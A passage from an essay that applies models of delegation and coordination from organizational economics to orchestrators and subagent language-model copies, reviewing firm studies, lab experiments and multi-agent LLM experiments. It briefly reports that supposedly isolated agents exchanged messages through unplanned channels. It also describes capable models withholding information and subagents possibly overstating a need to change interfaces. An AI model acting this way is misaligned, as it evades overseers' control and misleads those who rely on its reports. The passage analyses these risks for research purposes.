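As in most of the earlier comparisons, volatility that affects both divisions equally doesn't change who should decide. But Rantakari finds that a division's manager should have more authority if that division's conditions become more volatile than the other's.

His analysis also reveals a weakness in the case for decentralization. A manager may prefer not to listen to his colleague. Listening prevents mismatches, but it also leads him to accommodate his colleague, who will expect this and adapt further at his expense. If two units are equal and entirely selfish, each would rather not listen once δ is above about 1.6, although both do worse if neither listens. With δ = 5, their loss is 0.57 if they listen and 0.97 if they don't, while the centre's is 0.55. So communication between selfish units may break down in the same conditions where, according to the formula,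 it improves.

Rantakari illustrates this with the IBM personal computer. In 1980, IBM set up a small, largely autonomous division to develop it, when the PC market was changing fast and overlapped little with mainframes. In 1985, after the PC had become a great success and a possible threat to the mainframe business, IBM brought the division back under central control. Microsoft never gave its internet division that much autonomy. The division's work affected the rest of the business from the beginning, and Microsoft put the division under its operating systems division after the contest with Netscape.

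These histories fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Rantakari interprets both knowing the outcome. He considers IBM's 1985 decision a mistake in hindsight, though reasonable given what the company expected. A test of the model would need measures of dependency and authority that don't rely on what the firm decided.

### Information that somebody has to look for

Managers in these models know their local conditions without effort and can't prove what they know. In *When does centralization undermine adaptation?* (Liu and Migrow, 2022), managers instead have to gather the information, and can then disclose it in a form that others can verify.

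This removes much of the case for letting the units decide. An earlier paper, *Designing organizations in volatile markets* (Liu and Migrow, 2019), explains that a centre which receives verifiable reports is no longer at an informational disadvantage. It can also respond better when the relative value of the divisions changes, for instance because exchange rates move. In the 2022 paper, if managers know how headquarters weighs each division's results, centralization may always produce more information than decentralization. Headquarters' decisions may then be both better adapted to local conditions and better coordinated.

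The result changes if the managers don't know what weights headquarters will use. Centralization can then discourage them from gathering information, especially when coordination is very important, so decentralization can be best no matter how much coordination is needed. Alonso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but in their model the managers have the information and slant what they report, whereas in Liu and Migrow's they may never gather it.

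Rantakari (2007), in *Essays in Organizational Economics*, keeps cheap talk but lets the firm use pay to motivate managers to gather information. Centralization is then best only if coordination is important enough and aligning the managers' interests with the firm's would reduce the quality of their information too much. A manager paid for the whole firm's results has less reason to study his own market closely, so the firm may accept some bias and leave the decisions to headquarters.

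### What shared goals settle for copies

If subagent copies all want the best result for the whole task, λ is ½. Both temptations to exaggerate then disappear, S_C and S_U are zero, and the loss is 2δ/(1 + 4δ) whoever decides. In the model, an orchestrator therefore does equally well by keeping decisions or handing them over.

Something outside the model has to decide the matter, and the obvious candidate is the limits on honest communication discussed in the previous section. In the 2015 model of Alonso and colleagues, such limits can favour the centre even when nobody is biased. The 2008 result for managers with a small bias favours local discretion instead, because their messages become almost perfect as the bias disappears. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) also leaves out conflicts of interest, by assuming that all agents share one objective.

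A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that copies will choose the same interface, as in the earlier example of two workers who each followed their own files. And copies may not share a goal, since one briefed only on its own module may act as if λ were above ½. This is an inference from the model, not a measurement. If so, a subagent might report that a shared interface *must* change when a change would only be convenient.

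Narrow instructions can also hide mismatches from a unit, which is worse than making it biased. A biased unit still counts the mismatches that damage its own results. But if a subagent's tests replace every other module with a stand-in that always matches its assumptions, no mismatch will appear in its results, so it may adapt fully, as though δ were zero. With δ = 1 and no messages, full adaptation by both units produces twice the loss of the fixed plan, while complete selfishness produces a quarter less loss than the plan. It is therefore more important to tell a subagent who depends on its work than to make it give everyone's results equal weight.

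An orchestrator has remedies that a firm lacks. Copies don't need to be paid to work, so it can describe the goal of the whole task in every subagent's instructions. It can also ask a subagent that says an interface doesn't work to attach the failing test, which makes the report closer to the verifiable disclosure in Liu and Migrow's model than to cheap talk. An orchestrator that states in advance how it will weigh the modules against each other also meets the model's condition for centralization to do well. However, the managers in the model respond to incentives, while how hard a subagent looks for problems may depend more on its instructions and budget than on who makes the final decision.

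All of these comparisons assume that the designer controls who communicates with whom. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, so agents may communicate through channels that are not in the design.

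## Checking the predictions against firms and laboratory experiments

According to the models, a wider information gap between the centre and its units should always lead to more discretion, but greater volatility should do so only when the need for coordination is low. Company data can show whether firms divide authority this way, but rarely how far a unit moved when its conditions changed or what the firm would have earned under another arrangement. Laboratory experiments can show both, because the experimenter sets the losses and sees every message and decision.

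### Department managers at a Japanese retailer

The retail study by Dessein and colleagues (2021) covers 12 general merchandise stores in and around Tokyo, each with about 480 employees. Every department, such as fish, cosmetics or womenswear, has one manager, who reports to the store manager. All 189 department managers returned a questionnaire, and 168 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

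The company listed 15 tasks, such as pricing, ordering, training and e-commerce, and the managers indicated which ones their jobs covered. Dessein and colleagues measured delegation by the number of tasks each manager indicated. This is cruder than the response share, because a manager whose job includes pricing may still have to consult a superior, and the count doesn't measure how much prices change when demand changes.

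The managers also rated, from 1 to 7, how important smooth coordination with other departments was for doing their job well and how unpredictable local demand was. For about 130 departments that sell directly to customers, the researchers had a second measure of volatility, the average gap between actual and planned monthly sales over 24 months.

On average, volatility had no clear relationship with the number of tasks. A pattern appeared once the researchers let the effect of volatility depend on the need for coordination. In their basic estimate, one more point of demand uncertainty changes the number of tasks by

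2.06 − 0.33 × (need for coordination)

That means 0.74 more tasks for a manager who rates the need for coordination at 4 (the 10th percentile) and about 0.25 fewer for one who rates it at 7 (the 90th percentile). If demand uncertainty rises from 1 to 5, the first manager's job grows by about 28% and the second's shrinks by about 10%. Controlling for differences between stores changes the two coefficients only slightly, to 1.85 and −0.29.

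The effect changes sign at a rating of about 6.2, so volatility goes with centralization only for managers who gave the highest possible rating. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the effect of volatility weakens than that it reverses. When Dessein and colleagues split the managers into two groups at the median need for coordination, demand uncertainty had no significant effect in the upper group. But the measures based on sales had a significant negative effect there, which is the better evidence for a reversal.

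Managers' ratings of demand uncertainty are almost uncorrelated with the gap between actual and planned sales (the correlation is 0.01). Both measures produce the predicted pattern, which is reassuring if they capture different aspects of volatility, as the researchers suggest, but it is unclear which measure is closer to σ².

Dessein and colleagues then divided the tasks into two groups. Five *functional* tasks (marketing, customer service, property management, IT management and e-commerce) supposedly need a lot of coordination between departments, and ten *departmental* tasks, such as pricing and ordering, need less. The table shows the change in the number of tasks for a one-point increase in demand uncertainty.

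| Need for coordination | Functional tasks | Departmental tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low (4) | +0.39 | +0.31 |
| High (7) | −0.23 | +0.07 |

The need for coordination significantly alters the effect of volatility only for the functional tasks, as the theory predicts. The way the researchers sorted the tasks is less convincing. They asked how much discretion managers had when coordinating each task with their colleagues, and recorded a zero if a manager didn't have the task. The five tasks with the lowest average scores became the functional group. A task that few managers have is bound to score low, so functional tasks appear more centralized partly because of how they were selected. The selection method doesn't as easily explain why the two groups of tasks respond differently to volatility.

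Dessein and colleagues tested the prediction about the information gap by comparing each manager's experience with that of their immediate superior, since a less experienced superior probably understands local conditions less well. Managers with a larger lead in experience had more tasks, and the need for coordination made little difference to this effect. But the lead correlates at 0.73 with the manager's own experience, which the researchers had to leave out of this regression. Experienced managers may get more tasks because they are good at them.

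### What one company can show

Studying a single company rules out many other explanations. The managers had the same rank and pay rules and worked in the same region, so differences in national culture or bonus schemes can't account for the results. The researchers also tested whether managers of volatile departments were just too busy to take on more tasks. They used the number of subordinates as a sign of how busy a manager was, and found no support for this explanation.

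But nobody assigned volatility or coordination to departments at random. Delegation varied a lot between kinds of department and hardly at all between stores, and a fish counter differs from a womenswear department in many ways besides volatility and coordination. Controlling for the kind of department left the main result almost unchanged, as did controlling for managers' agreeableness, ambition and appetite for risk. These checks help, but they can't rule out that unmeasured differences between departments of the same kind affected the result.

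A more basic limitation is that the study shows how the company allocates tasks, not whether it earns more by allocating them that way. The results support the model only if the company is roughly right about how to organize itself. Its executives told the researchers that central decisions often made adaptation smoother than discussions between departments did, but the data could look the same if they were wrong.

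The uniform pay rules also make it impossible to test the effect of own-unit bias directly. Managers who hoped to become executives had more tasks. Dessein and colleagues suggest that these managers care more about the store as a whole, but add that they may just ask for more responsibility.

### Evidence from many firms

In *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, McElheran (2014) studied who had the authority to buy information technology in about 6,700 American factories belonging to more than 3,000 firms. This decision often involves a conflict between adaptation and coordination. Incompatible versions of the same design software at two Airbus plants delayed the A380 airliner by two years and cost the company $6.1 billion in profits. But a system that headquarters chooses may suit a plant so badly that its staff go back to working around it by hand.

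Plants that contributed a large share of their firm's sales were more likely to buy their own technology. McElheran uses this share to measure the value of local adaptation, which is the weight φ in Dessein and Santos's model. Plants whose production was more integrated with the rest of the firm were less likely to have authority over these purchases. Integration corresponds to β, the weight on coordination. Both results agree with the formula for the response share, which depends on the ratio of β to φ. McElheran also found more delegation where plants had an information advantage over headquarters, but she did not test the effect of volatility.

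Most firms gave purchasing authority to some plants but not others. This fits models in which the centre decides separately for each unit, and is hard to explain by a company-wide culture or a chief executive's taste for control. Larger firms delegated less, although they should have delegated more if the main problem were that headquarters has too much to read. McElheran thinks conflicts of interest may partly explain this.

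The 2010 working-paper version of *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms* also reports more centralization among plants that make similar products. Positively correlated conditions favoured discretion in the two-unit case, but similarity between plants may also favour centralization by making it easier for headquarters to learn about one plant from another, or cheaper to buy for all of them together.

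Unlike these two studies, *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) measures results. It uses one dataset on firms in ten OECD countries and another on American plants to compare firms that had given their plant managers more power before the recession of 2008–09 with firms that had given them less. The recession can't have caused these differences in delegation, because they were measured before it began.

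In the sectors that the recession hit hardest, the more decentralized firms did better. The result also holds when Aghion and colleagues measure turbulence by how quickly products come and go or by share price volatility. They describe decentralization as beneficial for the average firm in bad times and unsuitable in many other circumstances. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that differences in decentralization accounted for about 15% of the variation in countries' GDP growth after the crisis. The abstract of the published article no longer includes this figure, and extending the result from firms to whole economies requires many more assumptions than comparing firms.

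It isn't obvious which parameter Aghion and colleagues measure. In their model, turbulence only widens the information gap, but their data on products and share prices look more like measures of volatility. A wider information gap and higher volatility both favour discretion in a firm with little need for coordination, so we can't tell from the overall result which one is responsible. A better test would be whether decentralized firms lost their advantage when their plants depended heavily on each other. Aghion and colleagues did check that changes in coordination costs could not explain their result, but that check doesn't test whether the advantage disappears in such firms.

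The prediction about the information gap has the most support. Dessein and colleagues list several other studies that mainly measure this gap. For example, Huang and colleagues (2017) found that China's state-owned enterprises were more likely to be decentralized if they were further from the government that oversaw them. The evidence that volatility can favour the centre comes mainly from the Japanese retailer.

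### Experiments with a manager and two agents

Brandts and Cooper tested whether people distort their reports as much as the theory of cheap talk predicts. In Cooper and Brandts (2018), *Truth Be Told*, two divisions either chose their own product types or had a central manager choose for them. Total earnings were highest when the manager chose and all three players could chat freely. The divisions almost never lied to the manager about what they knew.

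*Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025) examined this further in a similar game. Two agents know the state of the world and their manager doesn't. Everybody gains if the agents coordinate, but the agents prefer different outcomes, and which outcome has the highest total earnings depends on the state. One "safe" outcome uses the same actions in every state and pays both agents equally. It works like a fixed plan because the group can coordinate on it without any information about the state.

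The same three people played together repeatedly. In some groups the agents chose their own actions, and in others the manager chose for them. Some groups could not send messages, some could send only messages from a fixed list, and others could chat freely. The table shows total earnings compared with the safe outcome.

| Communication | Agents decide | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lower | Not tested |
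| Fixed messages | Lower | About the same |
| Free chat | About the same | Higher, by about half of the possible gain |

In theory, when a manager makes the decisions, the agents should tell the manager nothing useful, and the manager should impose the safe outcome. This prediction matched earnings fairly well when agents could send only a fixed message stating what the state was. Those agents often lied, and they lied more when they could gain more by it. When agents could chat freely, lying almost disappeared and no longer depended on how much an agent could gain.

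Both agents already knew the state, so when they made their own decisions, they didn't have to persuade anyone of the facts. They could easily agree on an action in the chat, but they settled for the safe outcome more often than the efficient one. Letting the manager offer advice didn't raise earnings either, because the agents made efficient choices more often but also failed to coordinate more often. So the manager's advantage came from imposing the unequal outcomes that the agents were reluctant to choose.

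Brandts and Cooper don't know why chat makes people honest. In another treatment, they used fixed messages that imitated several features of chat, such as letting the manager ask for the truth and letting one agent point out the other's lies. This reduced lying by less than half as much as real chat did, and earnings didn't improve. Brandts and Cooper suggest that theories may underestimate how well centralization works because they overestimate how much people distort their reports when they can speak freely. Their game resembles the choice between two interfaces more than the choice of a batch size, so it doesn't show how much better a centre would do in the models of the previous section.

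### Experiments on the two-unit case

*Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019) tested the two-unit case with 238 students in Mexico City. Local conditions and decisions were numbers between −1 and 1. The payoff of a student playing a unit depended only on that unit's results (λ = 1), and a student playing the centre received the average of the two units' payoffs. The need for coordination was either 1/3 or 3. Each message could contain only a number. The students played 15 rounds, with new partners drawn at random each time.

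After making their decisions, the students were paid for guessing the others' conditions correctly. The average error of these guesses gives the residual variance share, S. The next table compares S with the values predicted by the formulas in the previous section. The last column shows the need for coordination that would best explain the decisions people made.

| Who received the messages | True δ | S, predicted | S, measured | δ implied by decisions |
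|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other unit | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| The centre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| The other unit | 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 15.6 |
| The centre | 3 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Students were no more truthful than predicted. All four measured values of S were higher than predicted, though only the first was significantly higher, and the last is very imprecise. Reports to the centre were significantly better than messages between units when δ was one third, as predicted, and the two did not differ significantly when δ was 3. Since Brandts and Cooper also found a lot of lying when messages were restricted, the form of the message may matter more than it does in the theory.

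Units gave more weight to coordination than the theory predicted, and the centre gave less. The usual worry about units with discretion is the opposite, that they will adapt too much and coordinate too little. When δ was one third, the centre did almost what each unit's report seemed to call for, as if the two decisions hardly had to match. As a result, the centre adapted better than the units and coordinated worse, the reverse of the prediction.

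In theory, the centre's loss in this experiment should be about 4% lower than the units' when δ is one third and 6% lower when δ is 3. The data don't confirm this. When δ was 3, neither adaptation losses nor coordination losses differed significantly between the two arrangements. When δ was one third, one arrangement had lower adaptation losses and the other had lower coordination losses.

Both arrangements also did much worse than predicted. The average loss was 1.90 points per team in each round, compared with the predicted 0.51. Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute 94% of the difference to poor decisions and 6% to poor communication.

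If every decision had been zero, as in the fixed plan, the average loss over the same rounds would have been about 1.31 points, based on the payoff formulas. The students would have lost less by ignoring all their information. Decisions that exactly followed their estimated average responses to that information would have lost only about 0.7 points with accurate messages, so most of the excess must have come from decisions that varied widely around those averages, like those of the erratic units in the two-unit case. The researchers also worked out what people would have had to believe for their decisions to be correct. In 43% of cases, the answer lay outside the range from −1 to 1, which means no possible belief could justify the decision.

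With practice, the bias towards coordination shrank among units with a low need for it, but there was no clear improvement in the other three treatments. The participants were students who had known the game for about an hour and had a new partner every round, so experienced colleagues may well do better.

The average bias did disappear when the researchers removed the uncertainty by letting everyone see both units' conditions. In this version, run with another 60 students and δ = 3, the decisions implied a δ of 3.4 for the units and 2.2 for the centre, neither significantly different from 3. Evdokimov and Garfagnini conclude that people give too much weight to whatever they are unsure about. A unit gives too much weight to coordination because it knows its own conditions but not what the other unit will do, while a centre gives too much weight to adaptation because it makes both decisions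 but has to guess the conditions.

In the researchers' simulations, ordinary risk aversion explains only 4% to 17% of the centre's failure to coordinate. The share rises to between 16% and 50% if the centre is also averse to ambiguity, meaning that it doesn't know how the units choose their messages and prepares for the worst case.

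## Checking the predictions against language-model agent systems

Language-model agents are convenient subjects for experiments like the ones with students, because a researcher can give a team of agents the same problem many times, change one detail of how the team is organized, and read every message. But most of the controlled experiments so far use problems with a single right answer. They show how well agents pass information to each other, and provide much less evidence about how far an agent should depart from a plan that others rely on.

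### Fifteen levels of delegation

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying discretion directly. It uses a number d, from 0 to 1, for how much decision-making goes to the agents that do the work.

At d = 0, a central controller handles the whole request. It plans the steps, picks an agent for each one and reviews the results. At d = 1, the request goes to a decentralized network, where the agent that holds a piece of work decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator breaks the request into units and randomly sends each one to the controller or the network. The units are very small up to d = 0.5 and larger above that. Within each range, the chance that a unit goes to the network rises from almost 0 to 1 or close to it.

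All five agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and differed only in the scores that described their abilities. Peng and colleagues tested 15 levels on five collections of reasoning problems, with 90 to 168 problems in each. They used one collection, MMLU-Pro, twice, with agents that had stored experience from different training problems, giving six settings. They ran five settings three times and the other twice.

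In five of the six settings, an intermediate level had a higher mean accuracy than both extremes. By itself, this count is almost no evidence that intermediate levels are better, because 13 of the 15 levels were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good and only luck separated them, the highest mean would fall on an intermediate level 13 times out of 15, and would do so in at least five of six settings about 81% of the time.

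The sizes of the leads are more informative. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Controller only (d = 0) | Network only (d = 1) | Best intermediate level | Intermediate levels above both extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 0 of 13 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 3 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 2 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 12 of 13 |
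| R-Bench-T | 55.8 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 13 of 13 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 13 of 13 |

The best intermediate level leads the better extreme by 4.8 points on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 1.5 points in the first MMLU-Pro setting. Chance could explain both leads. The differences between repeated runs give a rough estimate of the noise in these means. With that much noise, the best of 13 equally good levels would lead an equally good extreme by nearly 3 points on AIME and 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, on average, and a lead as large as the one on AIME would occur about one time in seven.

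It can't explain the other three, where nearly every intermediate level beats both extremes. But the intermediate levels are also the only ones at which the coordinator breaks up the request. At d = 0.0001, the controller still handles practically every unit, so the network has gained almost no authority over d = 0. Yet accuracy rises from 24% to 41% on SMFR, from 56% to 63% on R-Bench-T, and from 71% to 84% in the second MMLU-Pro setting. On BBH it rises from 22% to 75%. Peng and colleagues say that their results do not show that mixing the two systems causes the gains. The results can't isolate the effect of dividing the problem either, because the way the system carries out the work and combines the answers changes too.

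To test whether mixing helps once the coordinator has divided the problem, we can still compare, for each unit size, the mixed levels with the two levels at which practically all units are routed the same way. Across two sizes and six settings, the best mixed level beats both in five of 12 comparisons and ties in one. Four of the five leads are about one point or less. If routing made no difference, we would expect about eight wins by chance. We therefore see no sign in these data that a mixture is better than both pure forms.

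The better pure form depends on the task. Sending nearly all units to the network instead of the controller raises accuracy on BBH by 13 to 14 points, whatever the size of the units. It lowers accuracy by 2 to 8 points on AIME and by about 7 on SMFR.

### Why random routing does not measure latitude

Even if the experiment had no noise, d would not be a measure of the response share. Suppose that in the two-unit case, each unit independently gets full discretion with probability p and otherwise has to keep to the plan. The expected loss is then

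2σ²(1 − p + 2δp)

As p increases, the loss changes in a straight line from its value under the fixed plan to its value under full adaptation, so no intermediate p can beat both. The loss as a function of r is a curve that is lowest at an intermediate r. With δ = 1 and σ² = 1, letting each unit adapt fully one time in three gives a loss of 2.67, while having both units always adapt a third of the way gives 1.33. An experiment that randomly switches between control and delegation would therefore miss the benefit of partial adaptation even if it existed.

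The problems also give the agents little to adapt to. The question contains everything that matters, and the agents only have to produce one answer together. No agent faces local conditions that call for a different action from the others.

One result that does bear on the models is that accuracy varied more between repeated runs when the units were larger. This held in all six settings, with variance 1.1 to 4 times as high. Peng and colleagues suggest that larger units leave the agents more choices, so small random differences can grow more. In the two-unit case, this kind of erratic behaviour was one reason to prefer a fixed plan. The estimates are rough, though, because each level had only two or three runs. At d = 1 in the second MMLU-Pro setting, one run scored 46% and the other 82%.

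### How much survives a handoff

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In the chain, the first agent read the question and wrote an analysis without answering it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, and the last one chose an answer.

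| Agents in the chain (gpt-4.1-mini) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so three agents kept only about 28% of the single agent's advantage over guessing, and five kept none. With another model, o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three.

These losses are probably close to a worst case. The first agent's instructions were to explain what the question was about and which fields of knowledge were relevant. They didn't include copying the four options, although the last agent had to choose one of them. By contrast, an orchestrator usually still has the original task in its context when its subagents report back.

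On 50 of the questions, three agents passing on prose got 58.1% right, while three agents passing on a probability for each option got 75.2%. The messages differed in content as well as format, because an agent that writes down these probabilities has practically answered the question, which the prose instructions told the first agent not to do.

Ao and colleagues also prove that no network of agents can do better than an ideal decision-maker with all the same information. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is squared error, the loss from communication is the expected squared difference between the probabilities based on the full information and those based on the final message. This loss corresponds to Sσ² in the two-unit case, the variance that remains after a message.

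As a rough measure of this loss, they used the probabilities gpt-4.1-mini assigned to the four answers. Accuracy tended to drop more on questions where the chain changed these probabilities more, with a correlation of 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring S.

Models fall short of the ideal decision-maker, so dividing a problem can still help them, as it seems to have done in Peng and colleagues' work. But if every agent starts with the same information, adding agents can't add any, and neither can a tool that looks up what the model already knows. A single agent with access to Wikipedia answered 87.2% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than without it. On a separate set of questions about fictional entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

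### Facts spread across a team

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, studied teams whose members do start with different information. They built problems from 12 collections of material such as contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts, all of them necessary and together sufficient for the right decision. They then tested eight models under three conditions:

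- One agent receives all the facts and decides.
- Each participant receives one fact. A coordinator questions the participants one at a time and then decides.
- The team works in the same way, but the participants have to find their facts in the source documents.

Spreading the facts across a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. Making the participants find the facts lowered it by another 19.9 points.

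The 22.9-point drop is a better guide than the relay experiment to what an ordinary handoff loses, because each participant knew a relevant fact and only had to pass it on. The second drop concerns how well a unit knows its local conditions, which most models in earlier sections assume it knows perfectly. Some of this drop might have occurred with a single agent, which would also have to find the facts in the documents.

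The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when it had all the facts. This favours the single agent, at least when that agent is GPT-5.5, so it may slightly exaggerate the first drop.

Very short messages were part of the difficulty. When GPT-5.5 worked on 53 legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. This fits the assumption of diminishing returns in the model where workers divide up their meeting time.

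### Asking the right questions and hearing too much

Park and colleagues also tried other ways of collecting the facts. In a *round robin*, the participants speak in turn without a coordinator, and a separate agent reads everything and decides. Because one agent still makes the decision, we can use this comparison to judge how to report to a centre, but not whether the centre should decide.

On 59 finance problems, with two Qwen3 models, the round robin beat the coordinator by 17.8 points when each participant had one fact and by 31.4 points when one participant had all but one of the facts. The participants with relevant facts nearly always got to speak. The coordinator did worse because it asked specific questions, and a participant who knew several facts answered only those questions.

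When Park and colleagues repeated the conversations with the original questions, concentrating the facts in one participant increased the round robin's lead by 15.5 points. The increase fell to 5.9 points after they added a list of the topics each participant had evidence on and an instruction to report on all of them. When they replaced the questions with a simple invitation to contribute, the increase disappeared.

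This suggests that reports can be incomplete because the centre doesn't know enough to ask for what it needs, as well as because communication is limited or senders are strategic. Here, the centre's uninformed questions raised its own residual variance share, S_C.

Hearing from everyone can also do harm. On 44 tax problems, all participants sent their reports at the same time, including some who had no relevant facts. The team succeeded 69.7% of the time when nobody received source documents, but only 22.5% of the time when the participants without relevant facts received documents. When Park and colleagues had the final agent decide again without those participants' messages, success rose to 68.9%.

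Dessein, Galeotti and Santos recommended listening to only a few workers because time is scarce. In this experiment, the extra messages made the decision worse even though the relevant facts were still there. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the messages were long or because their content was misleading.

Across 11 types of problem, the best way to communicate depended on who had which facts. In the legal problems, for example, letting each speaker choose the next did 3.9 points better than simultaneous reports when the whole team already shared one fact, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra participant with no relevant facts.

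The best way for agents to share information also depends on how capable the deciding agent is. When the same Qwen3 model filled every role, speaking in turn worked better than reporting simultaneously. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision with the same participants, simultaneous reports worked best. Participants who speak in turn can combine facts from earlier messages, but they can also repeat earlier mistakes. Adding correct combinations of facts to the conversation raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model decided and by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. A capable centre seems to need less help from its units in combining facts.

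### Two copies with half the information each

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested copies of one model more directly. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a path through a grid. Each model worked both as a single agent with all the information and as two copies that had half each and could exchange messages up to 50 times. They ran each combination of model and puzzle 50 times in each arrangement.

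The weakest models lost about half their success rate when they had to work in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost some. For every model, the loss was largest on spatial puzzles and smallest on puzzles that involved satisfying a set of constraints.

With perfect communication, copies with a shared goal and a single answer to find would do just as well when the information was split between them. These copies had plenty of opportunity to talk but still did worse because they communicated poorly. In the failed conversations, Sun and colleagues often found agents stating facts that neither had seen, not asking for missing information, answering before combining what they knew, or accepting an answer without checking it.

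Instructions targeting all four faults recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval: 24% to 52%). So communication quality, which is usually fixed in the models, depends partly on how the designer instructs the agents.

Training may also help. Park and colleagues trained a small model to improve its team's final decisions, without rewarding any particular way of communicating. On 40 finance problems with larger teams than most of those in training, its average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, and the share of conversations in which every participant spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. In another experiment, they trained a coordinator and participants on contract problems. The coordinator learned to question everybody and still did so on merger agreements, but the score there barely improved (from 5.1% to 5.6%), which shows that better communication habits don't guarantee better decisions.

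Sun and colleagues used artificial puzzles and deliberately chose ones that allow several ways of describing the same thing, such as counting rows from the top or the bottom. This probably makes misunderstandings more common than in tasks with settled conventions. But Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports a similar problem with coding agents, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

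A stronger model may lose less when it has to share work, but it may also have less need to share it, so the smaller loss isn't a reason to split the work. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model can become too capable to benefit from a team. They compared forms of coordination while holding the instructions, tools and computing budgets constant. That control matters because, as Ao and colleagues point out, a team may appear better organized when it only has better tools or more information.

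### A shared goal does not ensure sharing

The models of own-unit bias predict that units with the same goal will report honestly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight language models told to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication. This separated models that couldn't do the task from models that could do it but didn't cooperate. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

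Own-unit bias doesn't explain this well, because biased managers distort their reports only when they expect to gain. Still, small incentives to share information improved the results of models that had withheld it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble with the task itself.

These results also differ from those of Sun and colleagues, who found that more capable models consistently lost less. In their puzzles, each agent needed the other's half of the information to find the answer, so an agent that withheld information would also have hurt its own answer. That may be why capability helped there and did not predict cooperation here, but nobody has tested this explanation.

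### Copies compared with mixed teams

Two copies of one model might understand each other better than two different models, or they might make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues also paired three strong models with a weak one, gpt-4.1-nano, which gives some relevant data. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. Two copies of gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.35.

| Strong model | Two copies of the strong model | Mixed pair, strong model as agent 1 | Mixed pair, weak model as agent 1 |
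|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| gpt-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each mixed pair scored lower than two copies of its strong model and much higher than two copies of the weak one. Its score was closer to the strong pair's, so the stronger partner had more influence on the result. But we can't tell whether copies work together better because they are copies, since every mixed pair included the weak model, which would lower the score even if the two models coordinated perfectly.

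A fair test would pair two different models of about equal ability and compare that pair with two copies of each model. It would also separate misunderstandings from shared mistakes, which do less harm in the two-unit case. The scores in the table don't show how often two copies made the same mistake.

The order of the agents may matter too. According to Sun and colleagues, *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found that having the stronger model start and the weaker one continue recovered most of the loss on a maze task. The table shows no consistent advantage to putting the stronger model first. Order made almost no difference for two of the strong models, and the pair with gpt-5 did better when gpt-5 was agent 2.

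### Whether agents hold back

The experiments by Peng, Park, Sun, Ao and their colleagues don't measure the response share. Their agents work towards a single answer, so no agent has to choose how far to adapt its own part when another agent's part has to match it. The experiments also don't vary volatility and the need for coordination separately, so they can't test whether volatility favours discretion when the need for coordination is low and a central decision when that need is high.

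The game that Evdokimov and Garfagnini used with students could provide the missing measurement. A researcher would give each of two copies of a model a number describing its local conditions, explain the losses, and have each choose an action without communicating. Over many rounds, the average change in an agent's action for each unit of change in its conditions gives r, and the remaining variation gives the noise, v. The correlation between the two copies' errors would show whether they tend to err together. The researcher could then compare r with the best share in the two-unit model, 1/(1 + 2δ), and check whether r or v is high enough for the fixed plan to do better.

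A capable model might work out the right formula from the description of the losses, which would show that it can do the mathematics but not that it limits its changes in ordinary work. A more realistic test would give a coding agent a module that would run better with a different batch size, and tell it which other modules depend on the current size. The researcher could then vary the number of dependent modules and check whether the agent makes smaller changes when there are more.

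## Setting the latitude of subagent copies

Without measurements of how far copies of a language model hold back, an orchestrator, or the person who writes its instructions, can still choose how much discretion to give for a job by roughly estimating what each arrangement would lose, then correct the estimates after some trial runs.

One example is a program that collects sales records from many shops. The orchestrator has split it into six modules (import, cleaning, storage, search, reports and export) and plans to have one subagent copy write each.

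### One decision at a time

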